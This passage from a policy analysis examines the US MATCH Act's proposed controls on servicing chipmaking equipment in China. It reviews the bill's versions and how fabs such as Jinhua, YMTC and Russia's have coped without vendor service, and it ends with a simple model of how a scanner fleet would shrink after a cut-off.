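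The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) sets two conditions for deciding when China can make a machine for itself. Chinese production must be able to meet 75% of demand in the countries of concern, and the machine must be good enough that advanced chipmakers elsewhere would buy it as readily as the market leader's. Chinese immersion scanners are far from meeting these conditions.

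### US jurisdiction over foreign machines

The US government can't license a Dutch engineer's work on a Dutch machine without some legal claim over the machine. The bill's claim rests on the term "applicable item", which covers foreign goods if any one of these is true:

- US technology or software went into making them, or into the plant that made them
- they contain more than zero percent US content
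- they contain a chip that somebody presumably designed or made with US technology

The House versions would lower the current 25% threshold for controlled American content to zero. The Senate bill leaves out the word "controlled", so even an ordinary American bolt might be enough to cross the threshold.

The change in the threshold makes little difference for whole machines, because the chips inside them would bring them under US jurisdiction anyway. It matters more for simple spare parts, such as valves or ceramic rings, which have no chips in them but might contain some American material.

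### The deadlines

Under the original House and Senate bills, US officials would have to start negotiating with allies immediately and list the covered machines and facilities within 60 days. After 150 days, they would report which countries had adopted equivalent controls, and the Commerce Department would impose US controls on vendors from countries that had not. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps to comply.

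If the president signed such a law on 31 December 2026, the deadline would fall on 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the full extension. Chinese fabs would have at least five months to buy parts and train staff, on top of the warning they have had since April. The sponsors foresaw this, so officials who wanted an extension would have to explain what they were doing to prevent stockpiling.

An ally could end the US controls on its vendors by adopting its own with the same practical effect. The Dutch government could then issue the licences again, but it would have to follow American policy. If it later relaxed its controls, the US controls would return within 60 days.

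The House versions of the MATCH Act would expire five years after enactment, while the Senate bill has no expiry date. ChinaTalk says the act would make controls almost immutable, which overstates the effect of the House versions.

### From a ban to a licence

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the House bill on 2 April 2026. Senator Pete Ricketts, also a Republican, introduced the Senate bill on 13 April with Republican Jim Risch and Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer. ChinaTalk describes the two bills as identical in substance, which is fair for the original texts apart from the expiry date.

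Baumgartner had softened his version by the end of the month. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which he prepared for a committee meeting on 22 April, gives allies 240 days instead of 150. It still requires a licence for servicing, but officials would no longer have to refuse one. It also no longer names Huawei and Hua Hong, so Hua Hong's older lines would probably escape the facility-wide controls. The House Foreign Affairs Committee later approved a version of the bill. In June Baumgartner submitted nearly the same terms for the House defence bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

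| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House texts of late April and June | Compromise reported in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days | Unknown |
| Servicing by foreign vendors | Licence, refused as a rule | Licence, refused as a rule | Licence, no rule stated | US permission |
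| Expiry | After 5 years | None | After 5 years | Unknown |

The defence bill offered the MATCH Act a better chance of passing than a separate vote, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. By mid-July the act was due to go into a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill, along with two bills on AI chips, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item republished by Senator Jim Banks's office. The Trump administration had not publicly taken a position on any of the three bills.

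Support in the House was less certain. *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that three conservative groups wrote to House leaders in August, asking them to keep the bills in the final law. One of the groups, American Compass, argued that China was exploiting gaps in the equipment controls. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill, and Cooper and Burke (2026) compare the two in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

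Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), relaying a Politico report. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the Pakistani technology site Paktechstan, reports that his was the last approval needed, as House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill. Under the servicing compromise it describes, ASML and other vendors would need US permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of facing an outright ban.

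As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final defence bill, so neither chamber had voted on it. The evidence for the details of the compromise is therefore thin, but they are plausible because they combine the Senate's 150-day deadline with the House's softer approach to servicing.

### What a licence requirement would change

If officials refused licences as a rule, ASML would have to plan on leaving China, because occasional exceptions would give it little reason to keep hundreds of engineers or a large store of parts there. With a plain licence requirement, the outcome would depend on the Commerce Department, which could approve routine repairs, refuse upgrades, or treat a memory fab differently from one making AI processors. It could also refuse every application without a new law from Congress.

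The length and scope of each licence would matter as much as whether officials granted it. If every replacement part needed its own licence and each licence took two weeks, the five-part machine in the earlier example would be idle most of the time, even if officials approved every application. A yearly licence covering a whole fab, like those that Samsung and SK Hynix received for 2026, would cause almost no delay.

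The House texts also restrict parts more tightly than labour. Servicing would need only a licence, but if an ally hadn't acted, the Commerce Department would have to prohibit exports of applicable items from that country to the listed facilities. An ASML engineer might then have permission to replace a laser module but no legal way to get one. If the final law keeps this arrangement, allowing servicing under licence will help mainly with calibration, diagnosis and advice, and the fabs will still run out of parts.

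The House texts are also ambiguous about servicing. Officials would have to certify each year that they review applications to service the listed facilities "under the same standard". This could mean that the United States and its allies use the same standard. But the preceding clause requires officials to presume that they will refuse exports, so the phrase could also mean that the same presumption applies to servicing. Lawyers for ASML and the Commerce Department could reasonably disagree about how much Baumgartner had softened his bill.

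The current administration would probably apply a licence requirement leniently, though a later one might be stricter. It still lets Nvidia sell its H200 processor to China case by case, and ChinaTalk expects it to enforce the act no more than it has to.

### The case for the bill

*Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) describes two problems the sponsors want to fix. Chinese companies can avoid controls on named firms by using subsidiaries and front companies, and Dutch and Japanese vendors can sell and service machines that American vendors can't. Kim argues that controls on chips achieve little if China can get the means to make its own.

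Unlike earlier controls, the bill's servicing restrictions would affect machines that China already has. FDD Action (2026), a Washington lobbying group that supports the bill, says that ending servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. ChinaTalk cites some experts who expect the machines to stop within one year. Neither source gives a calculation to support these estimates.

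American toolmakers' interests are more mixed. They complain that ASML and Tokyo Electron earn money in fabs that US firms had to leave, and Ricketts says the present rules put American companies last. ChinaTalk says servicing in China provides up to 25% of a vendor's income. That is far too high for ASML, whose service and upgrade sales in China were about 4% of its total sales in 2025.

But the bill would also tighten the rules for American companies, which still do a lot of business in China. The countrywide controls would cover their chokepoint machines too, so they could lose sales to fabs that make older chips. Baumgartner's later texts are meant to keep American companies from being the only ones restricted again. They bar officials from using the extension in ways that harm American companies' technological lead over companies in allied countries, and state that nothing in the act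 directs officials to impose controls that allies don't match in practice.

### The case against it

The Dutch government's main objection is to US law applying to a Dutch company working on a Dutch machine. Dutch diplomats have been making this case in Washington, including to members of Congress, according to a reader's comment below ChinaTalk's article. The bill would also be awkward to copy into Dutch law because EU law, according to the government, requires case-by-case review.

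ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October that passing the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to a Reuters report relayed by Zhang. The argument has some merit, because a Chinese fab that can buy ASML's scanners and have them serviced has less reason to use an inferior domestic machine. If it lost that option, Chinese toolmakers would gain customers and production experience.

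The argument would be stronger if China weren't already trying so hard to replace foreign machines. In *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, Chiu (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that China's new immersion scanners aren't ready for production and that continued allied and US servicing is helping them progress. He also thinks existing US rules offer a response, which would make the new law less necessary.

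ASML could also lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+, which is nearly all it expects to sell in China this year. Servicing accounts for only a small part of that, so a compromise on servicing would leave most of those sales at risk if the controls on new machines remained.

Japan has a similar commercial interest to the Netherlands. Chipmaking equipment is the largest Dutch export to China and the second-largest Japanese one, according to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who endorsed the bill in Ricketts's press release. Tokyo Electron is also more exposed to Chinese competition than ASML, because its customers can replace an etching machine more easily than a scanner. It could therefore lose customers permanently if servicing were banned. However, Japan depends on the United States for its defence, which may make an open quarrel harder for Japan than for the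 Netherlands.

China's government denounced the plan to put the three bills into the defence bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains, Chow reported in July (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). China could also retaliate, for example with restrictions on rare earths, which ChinaTalk mentions. Many high-technology products need these metals.

According to ChinaTalk, the bill might provoke less anger than a presidential order, because the president could tell Beijing that Congress had left him no choice. ChinaTalk compares this with the Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974, through which Congress restricted trade with the Soviet Union while the White House was seeking better relations. The December compromise would weaken that excuse because, if the administration can grant servicing licences, Chinese negotiators can ask for them.

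### Whether the US could force an ally to comply

Much of the US government's power over ASML comes from the company's dependence on Cymer's DUV lasers and the EUV light source, which come from San Diego. Under all versions of the bill, the Commerce Department could restrict what a foreign company does with American parts. It could, for example, let Cymer ship lasers to ASML only if ASML promised not to put them in scanners for China. If ASML broke the promise, the department would block the next shipment, without needing Dutch courts or customs officers.

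Servicing is harder to control in this way because an engineer may not need any American parts. Baumgartner's later texts therefore also cite an existing US rule, General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone from servicing an item they know was exported in violation of US rules. The Commerce Department would write to the heads of the foreign toolmakers, setting out their obligations and the penalties. According to ChinaTalk, a vendor that continued such servicing could face fines, seizure of assets or loss of access to American technology.

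ASML would probably obey such a law. It has factories, staff and customers in the United States, and it complied quickly when the US rules changed in October 2022. It would give up a small servicing business to protect much of the rest of its business.

However, the US seems unlikely to impose the harshest penalty. Cutting ASML off from its San Diego operations would stop it from building EUV machines, and might soon leave TSMC and Intel short of parts for the ones they have, which are used to make Nvidia's processors. The US could use smaller penalties first, but if the Dutch government backed ASML in defying them, the US would have to decide how much damage to its own chip supply it would accept.

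#### The Soviet gas pipeline

The United States lost a similar dispute in 1982. The Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry gas to Western Europe, and the Reagan administration wanted to stop it after the crackdown in Poland. With little consultation, it ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to halt work. European governments had some sympathy over Poland but were outraged that Washington claimed authority over companies in Europe. They told the companies to resume work, and within months Reagan lifted the sanctions.

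In September 1982 a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver equipment bound for the Soviet Union despite a US ban, holding that the United States had no jurisdiction over the sale. A Chinese customer with a service contract might try the same argument against ASML.

ChinaTalk gives several reasons why the MATCH Act might fare better than the 1982 pipeline sanctions. Washington has been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese governments for years, so the demand would not surprise them. Both governments have also implicitly accepted that the United States may use its foreign direct product rule to stop banned machines from being smuggled through other countries. And European leaders in 1982 saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security, whereas the bill threatens the revenue of particular companies. This last contrast is slightly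 overstated, since the Dutch government also regards ASML as a strategic asset.

A more practical difference is that servicing is ongoing. In 1982 a European government only had to order a company to ship equipment that was already built. Even if a Dutch court ordered ASML to send an engineer to Shanghai, it couldn't order Cymer, in the US, to keep supplying the lasers. For parts that come from America, the US government is therefore in a much stronger position than Reagan was.

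The bill would restrict the companies more effectively than the engineers who do the repairs. ASML and Tokyo Electron employ mostly local engineers in China, and even if governments forced the companies to withdraw, those engineers could stay. An engineer who left ASML for SMIC would be beyond the reach of both the US and Dutch governments.

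## What factories do when a vendor withdraws service

Vendors have stopped servicing fabs in China and Russia, which provides some evidence of how well a fab copes without them. None of these cases closely matches the one the MATCH Act's sponsors have in mind, in which ASML stops supporting a large fleet of immersion scanners that are already making advanced chips.

### Fujian Jinhua

Fujian Jinhua was a state-backed start-up that planned to make DRAM in Jinjiang. The United States put it on the Entity List on 30 October 2018, when it was "nearing completion of substantial production capacity", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd (Jinhua) to the Entity List* (2018). It had a $6 billion plant and a pilot line producing 5,000 usable wafers a month. Within months it was due to start full-scale production of about 60,000 a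 month.

Applied Materials' staff left Jinhua on the day of the announcement. KLA and Lam Research also recalled their engineers, and ASML pulled out within days, abandoning work on a second line, according to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018). Many of the engineers left without telling their Jinhua colleagues.

Jinhua's expansion stopped at once, but its pilot line kept running. In late November the company still intended to keep producing. Its managers were looking for other suppliers in Japan and South Korea, and the Chinese toolmaker Naura was still shipping it machines. Early in 2019, people close to the company expected production to end by March, about five months after the listing, according to a Financial Times report carried by the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay. They blamed a shortage of imported materials and didn't mention broken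 machines.

Jinhua had also lost its technology partner, UMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker that was developing the DRAM process and had sent about 300 engineers to Jinjiang. UMC suspended the work the day after the listing, and US prosecutors then charged both companies with stealing trade secrets from the American memory maker Micron. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* reports that more than 200 of the engineers went home and that UMC dissolved its DRAM team. Jinhua had no finished product, and any one of these losses might have been enough to make it fail.

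Jinhua is good evidence that vendors can leave within days and that their departure can stop a new fab from expanding. A half-built line depends on vendors far more than an established one does, because it needs them to install the machines and get each step working for the first time. The case is therefore weak evidence of how long a mature fab would keep running without them.

The plant was also recoverable. In November 2022, Huawei engineers were helping Jinhua restart the plant and refit it to make logic chips, according to a Nikkei Asia report that Lu cites in *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei*.

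### YMTC and other Chinese fabs

YMTC was much better established when American vendors left it in October 2022. It had been mass-producing flash memory since 2019 and was China's most advanced memory maker. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research started or prepared to withdraw their staff in the week the new US rules took effect, according to *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory*, a Bloomberg report on the transport news site TTNews. KLA and Lam pulled out dozens of support staff and paused upgrades to YMTC's machines, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*. The cut-off covered machines for making flash memory with 128 or more layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*.

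YMTC also lost a number of its own core employees, US citizens who resigned, according to TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory's Efforts at Tech Catch Up may Fizzle* (2022).

YMTC continued production after the Americans left, and its share of the world flash market, which had been below 1% in 2020, then passed 5% in 2023. Growth faltered in the second half of that year, and by the second quarter of 2025 the share was back below 5%. These figures come from 3DTested's *China's premier memory-maker YMTC struggles amid chokehold of US sanctions*, which draws on a talk by Choi Jeong-dong of the chip analysis firm TechInsights.

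Choi mainly blames the ban on new American machines, which kept YMTC from building more capacity. The loss of service seems to have hurt YMTC more slowly. The company has to use research engineers to adjust its production machines, so each new generation of chips takes longer to reach volume production, and by 2025 the machines in its Wuhan fab were showing signs of age.

3DTested also reports that multinational vendors have stopped all servicing of machines in Wuhan. This seems to conflict with ChinaTalk's account, in which ASML and Tokyo Electron still service advanced Chinese fabs. Perhaps TechInsights meant only American vendors, or perhaps the others service advanced fabs except YMTC's. If ASML has left Wuhan, then YMTC has operated for some time without any foreign vendor, which would be the best evidence yet that a fab can do so. But flash memory relies less on fine lithography than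 processors do, so this would not show what would happen at SMIC.

The memory market was also collapsing when the Americans left. Flash prices fell 55% between the third quarter of 2021 and early 2023, according to figures from the research firm Yole on StorageNewsletter, so YMTC had good reason to slow its expansion whatever the US government did. A company's market share can also fall while its output rises, if its rivals grow faster.

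One YMTC chip might show the effect on quality. TechInsights' *YMTC's Memory Developments Highlight China's Strong Position* found that a chip made with a newer process had 70 fewer layers than the previous 232-layer generation. TechInsights thinks YMTC simplified the design because Chinese machines had lower yields. YMTC told Bloomberg that the change had nothing to do with the yield of any particular equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's 3D NAND leader YMTC gradually switching to homegrown chipmaking tools*. YMTC was unlikely to admit a yield problem, but TechInsights was inferring the cause from the finished chip. Choi credited the same process family with more than 300 layers in 2025, so the setback didn't last.

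A source told Jiemian that YMTC finished another fab in 2026 and was planning two more, which would more than double its capacity (*China memory chipmakers expand capacity as prices rebound, supply tightens*). CXMT is also growing, with revenue nearly doubling in the first nine months of 2025.

Revenue is a poor guide to how well the machines are running, though. The value of China's chip exports rose by 104% in the first eight months of 2026, according to customs data reported by Zhang, but the average price rose by 96%, which implies that China exported only about 4% more chips. YMTC's new buildings are better evidence, because a company that couldn't keep its existing machines running would be unlikely to order hundreds more.

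KLA also stopped servicing every Chinese line that made advanced chips, and Lam removed its American engineers from China, according to S&P Global. SMIC nevertheless kept making 7-nanometre processors for Huawei. The pseudonymous lithography engineer @lithos_graphein (2026) notes in *Lithography War* that Chinese fabs managed this partly with Western scanners they could still buy. SMIC also still had engineers from ASML and Tokyo Electron. Its experience shows that a fab can keep running without American service on its deposition, etching and inspection machines while others still service its scanners.

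### Russian fabs

Russia's fabs were already decades behind when the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022. Mikron, the largest, mass-produces chips at 180 nanometres and makes small numbers at 90, according to the Russian investigative outlet The Insider. In 2022 the country operated five industrial ASML machines, which used light with wavelengths between 365 and 193 nanometres.

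Some of these fabs had trouble getting service well before the war. US restrictions in 2016 made servicing much harder for the chipmaker Angstrem, according to *Vital Microchip Sanctions Will Hit Russian Computing Power Hard* (Urusov, 2023). After February 2022, Western support for the whole industry largely ended, and ASML insists that it does not service its machines in Russia.

The ASML machines in Russia appear to work anyway. ASML describes them as 15 to 20 years old and extremely outdated, but Russian companies imported almost $3.5 million worth of photomasks for ASML systems in 2023, which they would have had little reason to do if the scanners didn't run. Much of the industry's other equipment is older still. More than 60% of the chipmaking machines at Element, the country's main microelectronics group, date from before 2000, according to CNews' *В главном микроэлектронном холдинге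 страны 60% оборудования старше 25 лет* (2026), and 43% of those, or about a quarter of all its machines, date from before 1990.

Parts reach Russia through middlemen. The Dutch newspaper Trouw found that small importers obtained ASML parts at least 170 times between February 2022 and December 2023. The parts are for machines from the late 1990s and early 2000s, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian firms bought Dutch microchip making machine parts via China* (2024). Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia is importing ASML equipment in parts to produce microchips* (2024) describes such imports as essential to keeping Russia's 90-nanometre production going.

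Russia lost far more computing power when it lost TSMC. The Taiwanese company had made almost all of the processors designed by MCST and Baikal Electronics, Russia's two main processor firms, and stopped supplying both firms almost immediately after the invasion. Servicing Mikron's equipment would not have replaced those chips, because Mikron had never been able to make them. Sanctions did close one fab, Crocus NanoElectronics, but it could do only half of the production process and relied on foreign suppliers for the rest. Another fab, Angstrem-T, had already gone bankrupt in 2019.

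Orders for Russian electronics also rose many times over after 2022, according to Ilyina (2023), so fabs had customers who would accept old chips at high prices. A commercial fab that lost vendor service might have closed for lack of buyers, even if all its machines still worked.

Old scanners are also much easier to keep running than immersion scanners. A machine that prints with 365-nanometre light uses a mercury lamp instead of an excimer laser. Chips at 180 nanometres tolerate alignment errors that would ruin a 7-nanometre processor. Fabs worldwide have been retiring machines of that generation for years, which provides spare parts. Russia is evidence that simple chip production can continue for years after a vendor leaves, but this offers little reassurance to SMIC.

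### Engineers and repair firms

If ASML and Tokyo Electron left China, their local engineers would still be there. Vendors also often use subcontractors, which in China would be Chinese companies, according to ChinaTalk. A fab could offer the engineers higher salaries and pay the subcontractors directly.

These people could take over the routine work and would probably keep most of the fleet running in the first months. But they would gradually lose machines to unfamiliar faults that ASML's specialists could have helped them fix.

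The Jinhua case shows that experienced engineers may not stay. Some Taiwanese engineers left as soon as US prosecutors brought charges, and an American official told the Financial Times that they seemed to fear the legal risks of working there. A Chinese citizen living in Shanghai has less to fear from American prosecutors than an engineer from Taiwan, but might still want to travel or work for a foreign company again.

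Even with enough money, a factory may not be able to find engineers where few exist. CNews reported in August 2026 that a planned chip plant in Alabuga, an industrial zone in central Russia, was advertising for people who could get ASML machines working. China has far more of these engineers because ASML and its customers have been training people there for years.

Chinese fabs could also turn to independent repair firms. A former subcontractor could continue under its own name and serve several fabs. What it learned from them would partly make up for the loss of ASML's worldwide records. There is little public evidence of what repairs such firms can make to an immersion scanner. They would be most useful for pumps, power supplies, robots and cleaning, where the work resembles maintenance in other industries.

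### Stockpiled, second-hand and copied parts

Parts worry ChinaTalk more than labour. It concludes that no one really knows how Chinese fabs would replace them after a cut-off.

**Stockpiles** are the simplest protection, and China has had years of warning. The German technology site WinFuture reports in *Großeinkauf* (2026) that China has bought up hundreds of modern ASML lithography machines. @lithos_graphein puts the number of immersion scanners operating there at about 350. China imported another 95 DUV machines of all kinds in 2025, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026). A fab with more scanners than it needs can let some fail without losing output, or strip them for parts. It would be more useful to know how many laser modules, sensors and control boards the fabs have in store, but nobody outside them does.

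Second-hand and smuggled parts have kept Russian machines going, and small parts are easy to hide in ordinary trade. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Chinese fabs had upgraded older ASML DUV machines with components from the secondary market. If so, engineers other than ASML's can do fairly demanding work on these scanners. But upgrading a working scanner is less risky while ASML still services it, because the fab can call ASML if the machine won't restart.

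Used parts would be scarcer for immersion scanners than for the machines in Russia, because few fabs are retiring immersion scanners. ASML also repairs returned modules itself, which keeps many used parts away from brokers.

**Copied parts** are common. ChinaTalk reports that third-party vendors sell unauthorised parts throughout the industry, sometimes made from leaked designs. A copy of a seal, a valve or a ceramic ring may work well. To copy a lens element or a position sensor, a maker needs to know the materials, the polishing methods and how to check the result, as well as its shape. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli et al., 2026) argues that there are limits to what China could learn by taking an EUV machine apart. The argument is weaker for immersion scanners, which are simpler and which Chinese engineers have worked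 on for years.

How well cannibalisation works depends on which parts fail. Suppose a fab has 20 scanners and can't buy any parts. The first scanner to break down becomes the donor. If the next ten failures involve ten different parts that still work in the donor, it can supply all of them and the fab still has 19 working machines. If all ten involve the part that broke in the first scanner, the donor can't supply it and the fab is down to nine.

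Cannibalising one scanner to repair another works well for control boards and sensors, which tend to fail at random. It is nearly useless for laser modules, because they wear out with use and the donor's will be partly worn too. A stage or lens moved to another scanner would also need recalibrating.

Most of the evidence that fabs cannibalise equipment for parts comes from Russia. ASML told The Insider that Russian companies had imported only parts of old, dismantled equipment from other countries, so they have been relying on parts from scanners that fabs elsewhere had stopped using. There is little public evidence of Chinese fabs stripping immersion scanners for parts, and most have had no reason to because ASML still supplies them.

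### Chinese light sources

Factories would most urgently need excimer laser modules for their immersion scanners. ChinaTalk names Beijing RSLaser as a Chinese company that could supply them if Cymer and Gigaphoton stopped delivering. In ChinaTalk's view, the MATCH Act is vague about whether those two companies could keep supplying lasers for scanners that ASML could no longer service.

A Chinese laser would have to emit light at 193 nanometres and keep it within an extremely narrow band, because a scanner's lens focuses slightly different wavelengths at slightly different distances, which blurs the image. Each pulse would need nearly the same energy, because uneven pulses make lines on the wafer too thick or too thin. The laser would also have to exchange signals with the scanner thousands of times a second, using a control system that ASML designed. Engineers without ASML's documents would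 have to work out that link themselves or get the details from someone who knows it.

ChinaTalk suggests RSLaser as a possible alternative but gives no example of an ASML immersion scanner running on one of its lasers. A fab might first try the laser on less demanding layers, where a small loss of quality wouldn't ruin the chip, and save its remaining Cymer and Gigaphoton modules for the finest layers. Those modules would then last longer, even if the Chinese laser were clearly worse.

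If RSLaser succeeded, it would remove the most predictable cause of failure. The scanners would run longer, but they would still depend on ASML for lens corrections, stages, sensors and software, and a less predictable failure would eventually stop them.

### Replacing the machines

A fab that can't repair a foreign machine can sometimes buy a Chinese one. This is already happening with deposition and etching machines. According to TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (2024), YMTC has been moving to the Chinese toolmakers AMEC, Naura and Piotech, although in 2024 it still relied on ASML and Lam Research for key machines. By 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated that 45% of YMTC's equipment was Chinese, far above the national average, and the company was preparing a trial line using only Chinese machines (Tom's Hardware, *China's YMTC moves to break free of U.S. sanctions*).

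TechInsights found that the replacement machines performed considerably worse than those from the leading vendors. CXMT may have to concentrate on easier products to get acceptable yields from Chinese equipment, according to Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 11*. But a fab can replace machines one process step at a time and return to the old machine if the new one fails, spreading the risk over years.

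Lithography is much harder to replace. In July 2026 a source told Reuters that China had begun mass production of its own immersion scanners, led by the state-backed company Shanghai Aishengna (The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, 2026). SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT are due to receive the first ones in 2026. Aishengna has taken in teams from older lithography firms, including Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment.

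According to TrendForce, Aishengna plans to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, which are small numbers for "mass production". If each worked as well as an ASML scanner, those 25 machines would equal about 7% of the 350 that Chinese fabs already run. At 20 a year, replacing the whole fleet would take more than 17 years. Aishengna will presumably build faster eventually, but its first machines will need months of tests before a fab trusts them with valuable wafers.

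The news still surprised people, and ASML's shares fell more than 7% in a day. Only a month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had put commercial-scale Chinese immersion scanners in the mid-2030s, according to ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). That forecast may still prove right, since a handful of machines is far from commercial scale. Analysts interviewed in Liu's *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (2026) thought ASML's dominance was safe unless the United States stepped in.

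Russia's first home-built lithography machine, developed with the Belarusian company Planar, makes chips at 350 nanometres, a technology from the 1990s, according to heise online's *Chip production*. China starts from a far stronger position, but neither country has been able to replace its ASML scanners quickly.

### Whether a service ban would teach China to do without ASML

@lithos_graphein, who claims 30 years in the field, thinks the MATCH Act would give China the scanner technology it has failed to develop by itself. ASML would have to stop servicing about 350 immersion scanners worth more than $25 billion. Aishengna could then service them, take them apart and copy them piece by piece.

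On this view, the most valuable thing in the scanners is their data. The scanners constantly record their performance in a form that even the fabs can't read, and ASML uses the records to improve its designs. A company that builds a scanner from drawings knows what each part looks like, but it needs years of these records to learn which parts drift, which fail early and how to correct for both.

ASML's departure wouldn't obviously make the data readable. Engineers would still have to get past whatever protects it, which a determined fab could try today. Fabs own their scanners, so they could also let a Chinese toolmaker dismantle one now. They probably don't because ASML might find out and stop servicing their other scanners. A ban would remove that risk, and this seems to be the strongest part of the argument.

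@lithos_graphein also thinks Washington has plenty of time. Nikon makes immersion scanners as good as ASML's and still can't get them into advanced fabs, so good technology isn't enough to win customers. If Chinese fabs can keep buying some ASML scanners, they will have little use for an unproven Chinese one, and the chips they make with existing machines will gradually become obsolete.

However, Chinese fabs aren't behaving quite like Nikon's potential customers. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT are taking Aishengna's first machines while ASML still sells to them and services what they have. Their government wants a domestic supplier, and several years of export controls have given them their own reasons to want one. YMTC's move to Chinese machines, the reported upgrades to ASML scanners and the prototype EUV machine all came before any general ban on servicing. Because the learning is already under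 way, a ban is responsible only for how much it speeds that learning up.

It is hard to judge how much losing vendor service speeds a fab's switch to domestic machines. YMTC's experience after 2022 suggests that it has some effect, but YMTC also lost the right to buy new American machines, which may have mattered more. It also had capable Chinese etching and deposition machines available. A fab that lost ASML's service would want a substitute even more urgently, but would have far fewer options.

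The Chinese industry site ICSmart thinks restrictions on maintenance would hurt Chinese chipmakers more than a ban on new machines alone, but would also strengthen the push for self-sufficiency over the longer term, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Proposes to Tighten China Chip Tool Exports* (2026). The harm would probably come first, because laser modules wear out in months, while stripping and copying a scanner takes years to yield a better Chinese machine.

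People who think the next few years of AI development will be decisive may therefore accept faster Chinese learning in exchange for lost production now. @lithos_graphein rejects that trade because Chinese engineers will keep what they have learned from ASML's machines, while a fab can recover its lost output.

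## How much chip output a service cut-off would remove

Published estimates of how long Chinese fabs could run without allied service range from less than a year to many years at reduced output. Most are published without a calculation, and several trace to one remark by an unnamed expert.

### Published estimates

The unnamed experts in ChinaTalk's article give the shortest estimate. They expect every affected machine to be inoperable within a year. Their estimate assumes that Chinese engineers can't do the vendors' work and that the fabs have no useful stock of parts.

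The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes a milder claim. Its *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) predicts that without ASML's maintenance China's immersion fleet would "significantly degrade" in a year. It bases this on an unnamed semiconductor manufacturing expert, who said that ASML needs to service its machines about every six months. If scanners stopped as soon as they missed a visit, the whole fleet would be down within six months, which is more than CNAS predicts. A missed visit presumably makes a scanner less accurate and more likely to break down.

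The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) also gives the six-month interval and warns that the fleet could run indefinitely with continued servicing. It takes the interval from CNAS, so it is not independent evidence for that figure.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Congress that China "likely could not continue to operate" its DUV machines without ASML, but he gave no timescale (McGuire 2025, *Protecting the Foundation*). He said China might keep its 7-nanometre production for the foreseeable future if servicing continued. McGuire, CNAS and the American Enterprise Institute all want governments to restrict servicing, which gives them a reason to stress the damage a cut-off would do.

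According to the business news site Quartz, Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that limits on ASML's repairs could leave some machines in China unable to run by 2025. ASML kept servicing machines in China, so the forecast was never tested.

Other analysts expect fabs to adapt. TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026) predicts slower expansion, higher costs and larger stocks of parts in the short term, and pressure on yield in the longer term. TrendForce doubts that outside repair firms could fully replace the vendors' precision parts and software. ChinaTalk's own analysis also predicts that local engineers would prevent a sudden halt, but adds that if ASML's scanners did stop, advanced chipmaking in China might end for some years.

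These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because a fab can lose a third of its scanners and still stay open, which would be consistent with both. YMTC's survival after American vendors left supports the view that fabs adapt, though that evidence mostly concerns machines other than scanners.

### An illustrative model of the fleet

A simple model shows which assumptions matter most. It has five quantities:

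- N is the number of working scanners at the start.
- λ is the share of working scanners that fail each month and would normally need a part from the vendor.
- r is the share of those failures that local engineers can fix anyway.
- k is the number of later failures that parts from one scrapped scanner can fix.
- t is the number of months since the cut-off.

If M scanners are working, λ(1 − r)M of them fail each month in a way that local engineers can't fix. The fab scraps one scanner and uses its parts to repair the next k, so it loses one scanner for every 1 + k of these failures. The fleet therefore shrinks by λ(1 − r)M / (1 + k) a month, which gives:

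working scanners after t months ≈ N × exp(−λ(1 − r)t / (1 + k))

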